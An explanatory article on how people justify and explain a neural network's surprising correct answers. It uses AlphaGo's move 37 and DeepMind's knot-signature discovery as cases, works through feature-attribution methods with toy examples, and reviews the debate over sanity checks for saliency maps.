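# Explaining a neural network's surprising correct answers after the fact

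## What does it mean for a network to be right without giving reasons?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Networks sometimes produce a correct answer that experts did not expect, without reasons that anyone can follow. People then have to work out both why the answer is true and what made the network produce it. The problem comes up in medicine, science and mathematics, but perhaps the best-known case is a move in the board game Go.

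In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In the second game, Lee had just put a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge to claim territory there. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a "shoulder hit", placing a black stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line. Players normally use a shoulder hit to press a stone down towards the edge, where it gains little. This one was so far from the edge that it seemed to give White all the territory on that side.

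*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a commentary written between the second and third games, records that Michael Redmond, the professional commenting live in English, thought the move was a transmission error. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply.

### How AlphaGo arrived at the move

After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Redmond had heard much the same from one of the programmers, who had looked through the program's files. The day after the game, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move began at the edge of AlphaGo's search and that the analysis of variations then raised it to the top. The 1-in-10,000 figure measures how human the move looked, not how good it was.

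The program's design explains both halves of that account. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played in Seoul had trained for months longer. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every legal move. The team trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, each time adjusting it to make the expert's move more likely. On positions held out of training, it picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time. The value network takes in a position and outputs one number, an estimate of who will win. The team trained it on positions from games that AlphaGo had played against itself, together with the results.

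The search ties these networks together. It runs many simulated lines of play from the current position, and at each step it takes the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + u(a), where u(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average score of the positions those tries led to. Each score mixes the value network's estimate with the result of a "rollout", a quick, rough game played from that position to the end. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most tries.

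A tiny P therefore delays a move without ruling it out. Suppose a favourite with P = 0.5 and an outsider with P = 0.0001 have the same Q. After 5,000 tries, the favourite's bonus has shrunk to 0.5/5,001, just below the outsider's 0.0001, and the outsider gets its first try. If the positions it leads to score well, its Q rises and it gets more tries. Chris Maddison, one of the program's makers, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but the search can "overwhelm that bias" when other moves lead to better outcomes.

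This is a sound account of what made AlphaGo play there, but it stops at the value network, which outputs only a number for each position.

### A won game and a good move

Spectators saw the move at once and knew the result when Lee resigned after move 211, but judging whether the move was good, and why, took analysis. People still disagree about how much it mattered. DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* held that the move "did not win the game" and cited expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, another top professional, blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee said he had never felt ahead, according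 to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), which also quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's own estimate favoured it from the midway point, while the commentators could not tell who was leading.

These witnesses are not ideal, because Hassabis has an interest in the story and the commentators were judging positions that AlphaGo may well have evaluated better than they could. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) later checked the move with KataGo, a stronger Go program that anyone can download. It reports that KataGo would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. This is better evidence for the move than AlphaGo's win, but KataGo doesn't give reasons either. Those have to come from human players. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the stone linked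 distant parts of the board, supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks.

The fourth game suggests that a surprising move can lead to a win without being sound. Lee's move 78 had the same 1 in 10,000 estimate, AlphaGo answered it badly, and Lee won. But Go Magic reports that, according to today's stronger programs, the move should not have worked, and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it.

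### Why the weights do not state reasons

A trained network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input numbers by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, typically replacing a negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and the last layer's output is the answer. AlphaGo's policy network has 13 layers.

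Training sets the weights by adjusting each one slightly, example by example, to improve the output. The policy network's examples paired a position with an expert's move, but didn't include the expert's reasons for it. The value network's examples paired a position with the game's result. Nothing in this procedure requires a weight to represent anything a Go player could name. An engineer can print every weight and reproduce the answer exactly, and still not have an explanation of why the move is good.

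It is also not always clear what a network's answer depended on. An input feature is a part or property of the input that can affect the output. If the input is a list of named quantities, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, the features come with labels, and we can at least ask whether blood pressure mattered. An image is a grid of brightness values. A single pixel means almost nothing, so the features that matter are patterns across many pixels, such as the width of a blood vessel or the texture of a patch, and nobody has a complete list of them. So when networks predicted a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, it was unclear which patterns they had used.

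A Go board falls somewhere between the two. AlphaGo receives it as a 19-by-19 image in which every point has a name, but much of what matters is spread over many points. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, single out "influence", the effect of stones on the areas around them, which nobody can measure exactly. Silver and colleagues gave the policy network some ready-made features, but its accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.7% when it had just the raw board and the history of moves. This suggests that the network could extract from the bare position most of what it used to predict moves.

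### Justification and explanation of the model

A justification gives reasons to believe an answer is true, regardless of what produced it. An explanation of the model describes what made the network give that answer. For move 37, the remarks about linked groups are a justification, and the record of probabilities, tries and scores is the start of an explanation of the model. Neither can replace the other. The stone might support the weak groups even if AlphaGo's calculation responded to something else. A complete trace of the calculation would show only that the program scored the move highly, and a bad program can score a bad move highly.

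People confuse claims about the board with claims about the program because the same words, such as "It supports the weak groups", can express either. Baker and Fan make a claim about the board when they discuss another AlphaGo novelty, an early invasion of the corner. The textbook sequence takes the corner but gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo leaves out some of the usual exchanges, so it takes the corner while giving away less influence. Professionals could test that argument for themselves, and at least one soon tried the idea in an official game. The argument would be just as good if AlphaGo had found the sequence by accident.

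An explanation of the model can also be faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computed, without being plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and vice versa. Hassabis describes move 37 as a display of foresight, which is plausible given where the stone stood a hundred moves later, but the published evidence is not enough to tell whether it is faithful. AlphaGo's rollouts did run to the end of the game, but in the published version the fast policy that chose their moves matched the expert's move only 24.2% of the time, so the rollouts are very unlikely to have followed the course the real game took. A value network that gave high scores to well-placed central stones, because such stones had gone with wins in millions of training games, would have led to the same move without any plan.

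Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between how people arrive at a claim and how they show it to be true. Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists accept the ring because of their experiments, and the daydream is not evidence for or against it. On this view, a network may be a source of discoveries, as a daydream may, and need not give reasons for its answers.

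We can judge a network's answer without knowing how it was produced only if we have some independent way to check it. Often the only reason to believe a particular answer is that the network has usually been right, and then the justification depends partly on how the network produces its answers. It may have been right because it used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection with the thing predicted. In that case, its record is weak evidence that the next answer is right.

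### How people learn that the answer is correct

The most common check is to run the network on cases with known answers, or labels, that it did not see in training. The cases must be new because a network can do well on its training cases by memorising them. The AlphaGo team first trained a value network on whole games, in which successive positions differ by one stone and share one result. The network memorised the games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. When the team took each position from a separate game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Such a test measures how often the network is right, but it doesn't show why any one answer is right or which features produced it. The result also depends on the quality of the labels. The policy network's labels were the moves of human experts, so a test against them would almost certainly have counted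 move 37 as an error.

Better labels exist for small problems. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used an exact solver to find perfect solutions to endgame puzzles and compared the program's choices with them. Nobody can do this for a whole game of Go, because about 250 legal moves at each of about 150 turns give some 10^360 sequences to examine.

In other cases a later experiment or outcome shows whether the answer was right, as when a patient develops the disease or a compound works in the laboratory. An experiment is better evidence than a single outcome because experimenters can hold other things fixed. The result of the game is weaker evidence about move 37, because 174 more moves followed it. But even a good experiment doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Hassabis cites an AI "co-scientist" which, in a study at Imperial College London, arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance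 that researchers had spent years developing and validating by experiment. Their experiments support the hypothesis, but they can't show how the system reached it or how much of it was already in the decades of literature the system had analysed.

A third check, available in mathematics, is formal proof. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, writes proofs in a language that lets a program check every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the statement as written follows from the axioms, and nobody has to trust the network. This is the strongest justification available, but a mathematician may confirm thousands of correct steps without understanding why the theorem holds. The proof also doesn't explain why the network tried those steps rather than others.

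### What "appears to reason" could mean

Lee Sedol thought AlphaGo was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities until he saw move 37, according to a remark quoted on Google DeepMind's page about the program. Many people have reacted to a network in the same way, and they often say that it appears to reason. They may mean only that it behaves as if it reasons, because a person would have to reason to get the same answer. Or they may mean that it goes through intermediate steps that determine the answer, so that different steps could have led to a different one.

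AlphaGo has played both with and without a procedure for reading ahead. A version of its policy network that had improved through self-play won 85% of its games without search against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. To an opponent, the network must have looked like a player who reads ahead, though it had no procedure for doing so. The full AlphaGo does have intermediate steps that determine its answer. The lines it examines determine how many times it tries each move, and those counts determine which move it plays. Silver and colleagues printed these steps for one move in an informal game against Fan Hui, including the reply that the search expected. Fan played a different move and said afterwards that he preferred the program's suggestion.

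However, each of those lines is scored in part by a single pass through the value network. Researchers can't tell from the output whether anything that happens within the network's layers deserves to be called a step. To find out, they have to look inside, as they later did when they searched for chess concepts in AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

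## How do researchers find out which input features a network relied on?

Researchers can learn a good deal about a network before they look inside it by changing the input, or calculating what a change would do, and seeing how the output changes. From this they work out an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to the output. An attribution is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after training for a network that wasn't designed to produce explanations. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map.

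The trouble is that "how much a feature contributed" can mean several things, and each of the common methods measures something different. A toy function is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

A simple example is a network that adds two features together but caps the output at 1, so either feature at 1 is enough to produce an output of 1. The baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", is (0, 0), where the output is 0. When both features are 1, the output is 1. The two features together therefore raise the output by 1, and the question is how much of that increase to credit to each.

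### Nudging a feature and removing it

Gradient saliency is the cheapest method. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay put. A feature's score is the size of its gradient at the actual input:

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

A feature's gradient measures how much a tiny change to that feature would change the output. Training software already calculates gradients to adjust the weights, so it can score every pixel of an image with one more pass. At (1, 1), both features of the toy function score zero, because their sum is 2 and a small change leaves it well above 1, where the function is flat.

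With occlusion, researchers ask how much the output would fall if the feature were missing:

oᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline value).

For an image, researchers typically slide a grey square across the picture and record the drop in the output at each position. In the toy example, f(0, 1) is still 1, so removing x₁ doesn't change the output. Removing x₂ doesn't either, so both features score zero again.

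These zeros are correct answers to the questions asked, but the features still played a part, because removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. Real data often has this kind of redundancy. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, carry much the same information.

It therefore helps to check one method against another. *ConwayNet* (2026) calculates gradient saliency for networks that recognise handwritten characters, then tests the networks with noise added to the background. One convolutional network, a type that scans an image for local patterns, had only 1% of its saliency on the background away from the character and scored 98.2% with noise there. A plainer version had 13% of its saliency on the background and scored 86.2%. The noise test agreed with the saliency maps for these two networks but not for a different type of network in the same paper, because that network's maps reflected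 a sensitivity that came with its design rather than what it relied on.

### Dividing the output among the features

Integrated gradients deals with the flat spot by starting somewhere else. Researchers move in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and add up the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In the toy example, the path runs through the points (t, t), where the sum of the features is 2t. Each gradient is 1 until t reaches 0.5, where the function levels off, and 0 after that. The integral for each feature is therefore 0.5, and so is its score.

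The scores always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Each score measures how much of that difference one feature contributed along the path from the baseline to the input, so the scores depend on the baseline. A black pixel scores zero against an all-black baseline, even if its blackness is what identifies the object, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

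Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. We add them one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output rises as each arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. There are n features, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the toy function, the two features can be added in two orders. If x₁ is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ is added first, the whole increase is attributed to x₂ instead. Each feature's average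 contribution is 0.5.

SHAP is a family of methods that apply this idea to machine learning. The calculation grows quickly with the number of features (17 features have 131,072 possible sets), so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model. Users also have to choose what replaces an "absent" feature, such as a baseline value or values from other examples, and the choice can change the scores.

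Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on the toy function because it is symmetric in its two features, but they can differ on other functions. For g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂², with the same input and baseline, integrated gradients gives the features 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values.

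### Image regions and local stand-ins

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks. These turn an image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where some learned pattern appears. Researchers usually take the last stack and calculate, for each map Aₖ, the average gradient of the chosen class's score over all the positions in the map. That average is the map's weight wₖ. They then combine the maps:

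heat map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Finally, they enlarge the result and lay it over the image. It shows which regions contained patterns that raised the score for that class, but only coarsely. If the last grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224, each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Such a map may show that the score for "dog" came from the dog and not the grass, but it won't show which detail of the dog.

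LIME takes another route and builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one input. Researchers make many altered copies z of the input, for example by switching patches of an image or words of a text on and off, and run the network on all of them. They then look for the simple model g, usually a linear one, that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity,

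where the sum runs over the copies and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of g are the scores. They tell us which simple rule would best imitate the network around here, and somebody has to decide how far "around here" extends. Leave out the penalty and fit a line to the toy function at its four on-off combinations, with equal weights, and each feature scores 0.5. Halve a copy's weight for every feature that is off, and each scores 0.33. Use only tiny nudges around (1, 1), and each scores 0.

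All these methods can locate a region without showing which of its properties matter. This is one reason researchers studying retinal photographs turned to counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a photograph that change the network's output. The scores can also mislead, as researchers have since shown in tests and, for some methods, proved mathematically.

### Predicting a knot's signature from its geometry

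Pure mathematics is useful for testing attributions, because people can sometimes prove whether the features an attribution identifies matter. The best-known attempt at such a test concerns knots.

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two loops count as the same knot if we can deform one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart by calculating invariants, quantities that stay the same however we deform the loop. Some are algebraic, such as the signature, an even whole number that depends on how the knot twists and crosses itself. Others are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural "hyperbolic" geometry, in which we can measure lengths and volumes. The two kinds of invariant come from quite different parts of mathematics, and nothing in existing theory suggested that the signature was related to the geometry.

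In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind researchers and mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney looked for a relation between a knot's signature and its geometric measurements by training a network to predict the signature from the measurements. The network was small, with three hidden layers of 300 units, and the team didn't need to tune its settings. On knots not seen in training, it gave the right signature 78% of the time, against a chance baseline of 25%. When it was wrong, it was off by only 2, which is the next possible value up or down.

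The number of knots used in the experiment is unclear. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, a 2021 review by the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis, gives a figure of 2.7 million. That matches the sum of two datasets that Davies and colleagues list separately: about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings, from a published census, and about a million random diagrams with 80 crossings. They describe the 78% network as trained on "randomly sampled knots", so it may not have used all 2.7 million.

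Accounts of the inputs differ too. Davis counts "about 12" geometric invariants and complains that the lists in the Nature paper do not quite match. A later repetition of the experiment used 17. Both figures may be right, because one quantity can take up several inputs. Davies and colleagues entered each complex number as two real numbers, and each categorical quantity as a row of zeros with a single 1. If one of 12 quantities were a category with six possible values and the other 11 were single real numbers, the network would receive 17 numbers. Their chart shows only one bar for each categorical quantity because they took the largest score in its row.

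### Three features

An accuracy of 78% suggested that there was something to find, but not what it was. To see which measurements mattered, the team used gradient saliency in this form:

rᵢ = (1/|X|) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

The sum runs over all the knots in a dataset X, so the score is an average and doesn't explain any one answer. L is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, and it is large when the network gives the correct signature a low probability. The score therefore measures how sensitive the loss is, on average, to small changes in a feature.

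A network's weights depend partly on its random starting point, so a ranking from a single network might be an accident. The team retrained the model 10 times, with a different random start and a different split of the data each time, and calculated error bars for the scores. Three features stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot. This surface is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, and the hyperbolic geometry lets us unroll it onto a flat plane. Going once around the tube moves us across the plane by a certain distance in a certain direction, which mathematicians write as a complex number μ, the meridional translation. Going once along the knot gives λ, the longitudinal translation. We can turn the plane so that λ is a real number. The three features were λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

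The team then trained a new network on these three numbers alone, and it did about as well as the original. This check is stronger than the retrainings, but it tests something different. It shows that the three numbers contain about as much usable information on the signature as the whole list. The original network might still have used other measurements that overlap with these three. This hardly mattered to the mathematicians, who wanted to learn about knots and could use a shorter list of measurements to investigate however the network worked.

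### From the features to a theorem

The next step was human. With three quantities to think about, the mathematicians came up with a single new one, the "natural slope":

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part and K is the knot. It has a geometric meaning. Start on the loop that goes around the tube and walk straight off at a right angle to it. Eventually you return to the loop, having gone once along the knot minus some multiple s of the trip around the tube. Your total movement across the plane is λ − sμ. For this to be at right angles to μ, the ratio (λ − sμ)/μ must have no real part, and that makes s equal to Re(λ/μ).

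A plot of the slope against the signature σ showed a clear straight line, with σ roughly half the slope. For example, if λ = 10 and μ = 1 + i, the slope is 5 and half of it is 2.5, so the predicted signature is 2, the nearest possible value. A linear model with the slope as its only input reached 78% accuracy, the same as the original network with all its measurements.

The team's first conjecture was that the gap between the two sides depends at most on the volume of the space around the knot. There would be constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

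|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂.

The inequality was false, even though several large datasets supported it. The mathematicians suspected which kinds of knots might violate it and built about 36,000 of them by closing up braids that twist the same strands around each other many times. Some of them did violate the inequality. Such knots are unusual, which is why the problem had not shown up in millions of census and random knots.

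The repair brought in another geometric measurement that had scored fairly high in the attribution. The injectivity radius, inj(K), becomes small when the space contains a very short closed path. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Davies and colleagues found from the knots they had calculated that c is at least 0.23392, and they thought it reasonable to guess that it is at most 0.3. Davies, Juhász and colleagues published the full proof in *Geometry & Topology* in August 2024 as *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*.

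The proof justifies a claim about knots and doesn't depend on the network. It is also much too weak to justify the network's individual answers. If c is 0.3, then for a knot with volume 10 and injectivity radius 0.5, the theorem allows 2σ to differ from the slope by 24. The signature could therefore be 12 away from half the slope, while the network was never off by more than 2 on its test knots. A more accurate attribution wouldn't explain why the typical knot's signature is so much closer to half the slope than the theorem requires, which is a further question about knots.

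### Why a later network gave a different ranking

In 2024 another team repeated the experiment with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. A KAN learns a curve for each connection instead of the single weight used in an ordinary network, and people can look at these curves. The KAN had 17 inputs and about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 200,000 in the original network, and reached 81.6% accuracy. The same three features ranked highest, but the KAN's curves put the real part of μ first, while the original attribution had put the imaginary part first.

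The team suggested that subtle differences in the algorithms might be responsible. The formula for the slope suggests another possible reason. Write μ = a + bi, with λ real. Then

slope = λa / (a² + b²),

and we can calculate its gradients by hand. These are the values at two points with λ = 10:

| Point | Gradient for λ | Gradient for a (real part) | Gradient for b (imaginary part) |
|---|---|---|---|
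| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −5 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At the first point, the imaginary part matters most and the real part doesn't matter at all. At the second point, the reverse is true, even though the formula is the same. The gradient is larger for b when the size of a is between about 0.41 and 2.41 times the size of b, and larger for a outside that range. An average over a dataset therefore depends on how many of its knots fall inside the range. It also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Davies and colleagues rescaled each input by its variance, so a "small change" was a bigger step for a feature that varies a lot. Two sound attributions could therefore rank the features differently. This doesn't prove that the original ranking came about in this way, because Davies and colleagues took gradients of a trained network's loss, not of the slope.

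The KAN team also tested each feature alone. The real part gave 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part 43.8%. This fits the formula, in which the sign of *a* determines the sign of the slope, while *b* affects only its size. So the real part is the better choice if only one feature can be kept, even if the imaginary part has the larger average gradient.

They even found a formula without b, the imaginary part, that reached 77.8%, almost as good as the original network. Anyone guided by accuracy alone might have dropped b and missed the natural slope, which needs it. The mathematicians had a reason to keep it because Re(λ/μ) has a geometric meaning, which accuracy scores don't measure.

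### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

According to DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021), the mathematicians who reviewed the work called its results the first significant mathematical discoveries made with machine learning. Davis thought the claims were overstated. He breaks the knot project into 11 steps and finds that only two of them, training and attribution, used machine learning. People chose the candidate measurements, invented the slope, suspected the counterexamples and proved the theorem. They learned from the network that three of the measurements provide most of the predictive power.

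Davis also argues that the researchers could have learned this with less effort. Deep learning does best with inputs such as images, which have a great many low-level features and no small set of them that determines the answer. This problem had about a dozen inputs, three of which mattered, a simple formula connecting them to the answer, and millions of examples. Davis thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, would have been more suitable. He admits that he knows little knot theory, but this argument doesn't require much knowledge of it.

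Later results mostly favour him. After the KAN appeared, a group at Georgia Tech reported, in public but unpublished work, that an ordinary network with only 60 adjustable numbers reached 80%. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises researchers always to try simple methods first, since linear models and decision trees often match deep networks on structured mathematical data. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes one of the earliest conjectures found in this way, about a symmetry group in physics called E₆. Researchers found it by applying attribution to a logistic regression, a conventional statistical model, and mathematicians later proved it.

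Still, the most conventional statistical method, correlating each measurement with the signature, would probably have failed. Replacing a knot with its mirror image reverses the signs of σ and a but leaves λ and b unchanged. In a collection that contains mirror images equally often, λ and b would therefore have no correlation with the signature, and only a would have stood out. Finding all three requires a method that can detect features working in combination. Decision trees and support vector machines can do that, so Davis's point still holds, but a neural network was a reasonable first choice for people who didn't yet know that the answer would be so simple.

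Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. He argues that grasping something intuitively means seeing why it makes sense, and that nobody gets this from being told that a pattern holds 78% of the time, mostly because of three features. He seems right about what the network supplied. But "guide" may be a weaker claim than he supposes, because people can use an attribution to decide where to look even if it doesn't show what they will find.

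### Permutations, where the network did more

Davis grants that deep learning played a much larger part in the Nature paper's second result, which concerns permutations, or rearrangements of an ordered list. For suitable pairs of permutations, mathematicians can draw a graph called a Bruhat interval, which shows how to get from one to the other by swapping two items at a time. For each pair, they can also calculate a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the theory of symmetry. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the unlabeled graph determines the polynomial. The graphs are hard to understand intuitively, since the largest in the study's range has 362,880 nodes.

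Davies and colleagues trained a network on about 24,000 of these graphs to predict the polynomial's coefficients. They based its design on known methods for calculating the polynomial from labelled graphs. According to Davis, accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% depending on the coefficient, and rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the team gave the network only a part of the graph that earlier research had suggested.

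The team then calculated gradients for the nodes and kept the top 1%. "Extremal" swaps, those involving the first or last position in the list, were more common among the edges connecting these nodes than in the data as a whole. The pattern held over 10 retrainings. Nobody had expected it or could have put it there by accident, because the network never received the labels showing which swap each edge represents.

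The mathematicians discovered, by thinking about extremal swaps, that every such graph splits into a hypercube (a cube generalised to any number of dimensions) and a copy of a smaller interval, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from these two parts. But a graph may have several hypercube decompositions, and finding the one in the theorem requires the labels. The team therefore conjectured that every decomposition gives the right answer, which would settle the 1980s conjecture for permutations. They checked their conjecture on about 3 million intervals and more than 130,000 larger ones.

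The knot conjecture had shown that checks on that scale are weaker evidence than they seem. The new conjecture was still unproved in May 2026, when *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) described the 1980s conjecture as one of the most intriguing open problems in its field. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since resolved the 1980s conjecture.

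### The same method in 2025 and 2026

Others have since adapted the procedure. *How to Use Deep Learning to Identify Sufficient Conditions* (2025) uses it to look for conditions that guarantee that a graph is e-positive, meaning that certain coefficients calculated from the graph are never negative. High accuracy alone was not enough, because a condition with exceptions does not guarantee the property, so the training penalised false positives heavily, with the goal that every graph the network accepted would be e-positive. Saliency maps then suggested that e-positivity depends more on continuous measurements of a graph than on whole-number ones, and several conjectures followed. These remain unproven, so it is too early to say whether the maps identified the right features. *AI for Mathematics* also reports a result about affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, objects from algebraic geometry,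 that came from a framework modelled on the one in the Nature paper.

The most recent work also automates much of the mathematicians' part. Zeng and colleagues built a system in which an agent based on a large language model generates data, trains a small model, interprets it, states a conjecture and searches for counterexamples. They tried it on five problems in algebraic combinatorics. In one, the agent trained decision trees to predict when certain numbers called Kronecker coefficients are zero. Each coefficient is defined by three partitions (ways of writing a whole number as a sum), and the importance scores were highest for the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to a condition that mathematicians had already proved. The agent then conjectured a natural extension to the two largest parts, which a counterexample refuted. The attribution did pick out features that matter,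 but in this case it didn't lead to a new theorem.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether an explanation of the model helps anyone find a correct rule, which the knot project never did. They gave two agents the same predictions from a network trained on another of the problems and asked each to write a rule for choosing a valid swap in a permutation. One agent also saw how the predictions changed when the experimenters replaced the output of a component inside the network with its output on a different example. This method is related to occlusion, but it alters parts of the network instead of the input. On 249 new pairs of examples, the rule written from predictions alone chose valid swaps for both examples in 174 pairs, and the other agent's rule did so in 214. The test compared only two rules, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other problems.

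## How far can an explanation made after the fact be trusted?

The knot attribution became trustworthy only afterwards, when a network trained on three measurements did as well as the original and mathematicians proved a theorem about them. Most attributions never get such a check. Instead, people look at a saliency map and decide whether it makes sense. This can mislead them into concluding that a network recognised a bird's outline because the map highlights it. A method that merely traced the outlines in the photograph, regardless of what the network did, would produce an equally convincing map.

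### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a saliency map explains a network. The first replaces the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. A map that explains the network should then change. The team randomised Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, in 17 steps from the output layer down, until nothing learned was left. After each step they redrew the maps and measured how closely they resembled the originals. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the work on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

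In the second test they randomly shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these examples right. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. If a map is the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

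Plain gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which gives a cleaner picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

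With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when the team kept positive and negative scores apart, but much of the resemblance remained when they ignored the signs. It remained because of the baseline. A black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, so the map of a white digit on black shows the digit even if the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one when it comes from a network trained on shuffled labels.

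### The dispute over the test

Other researchers soon argued that a method can fail a sanity check without ignoring the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed such failures to the choice of images. The digit images contain only a digit, so a trained network should respond to it and an untrained one probably will too. Two similar maps may both be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the right maps had to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for untrained networks but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

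Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the test rewards noise. It gives the best score to the method whose maps change most, so a method that drew random dots would do extremely well, because two sets of random dots don't resemble each other. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, but the test will give it a lower score for doing so.

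Another test was to blur parts of the image and check whether the regions with high scores were the ones that affected the output. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient or integrated gradients. That doesn't fully restore confidence in it, because an edge detector might also do quite well on a photograph where the main object has most of the edges.

Both groups accept that an explanation of a model must depend on the model, but they dispute using the size of the change to rank methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task. Yona and Greenfeld's espresso experiment showed that a method can fail on one task and pass on another, so "necessary" needs qualifying too.

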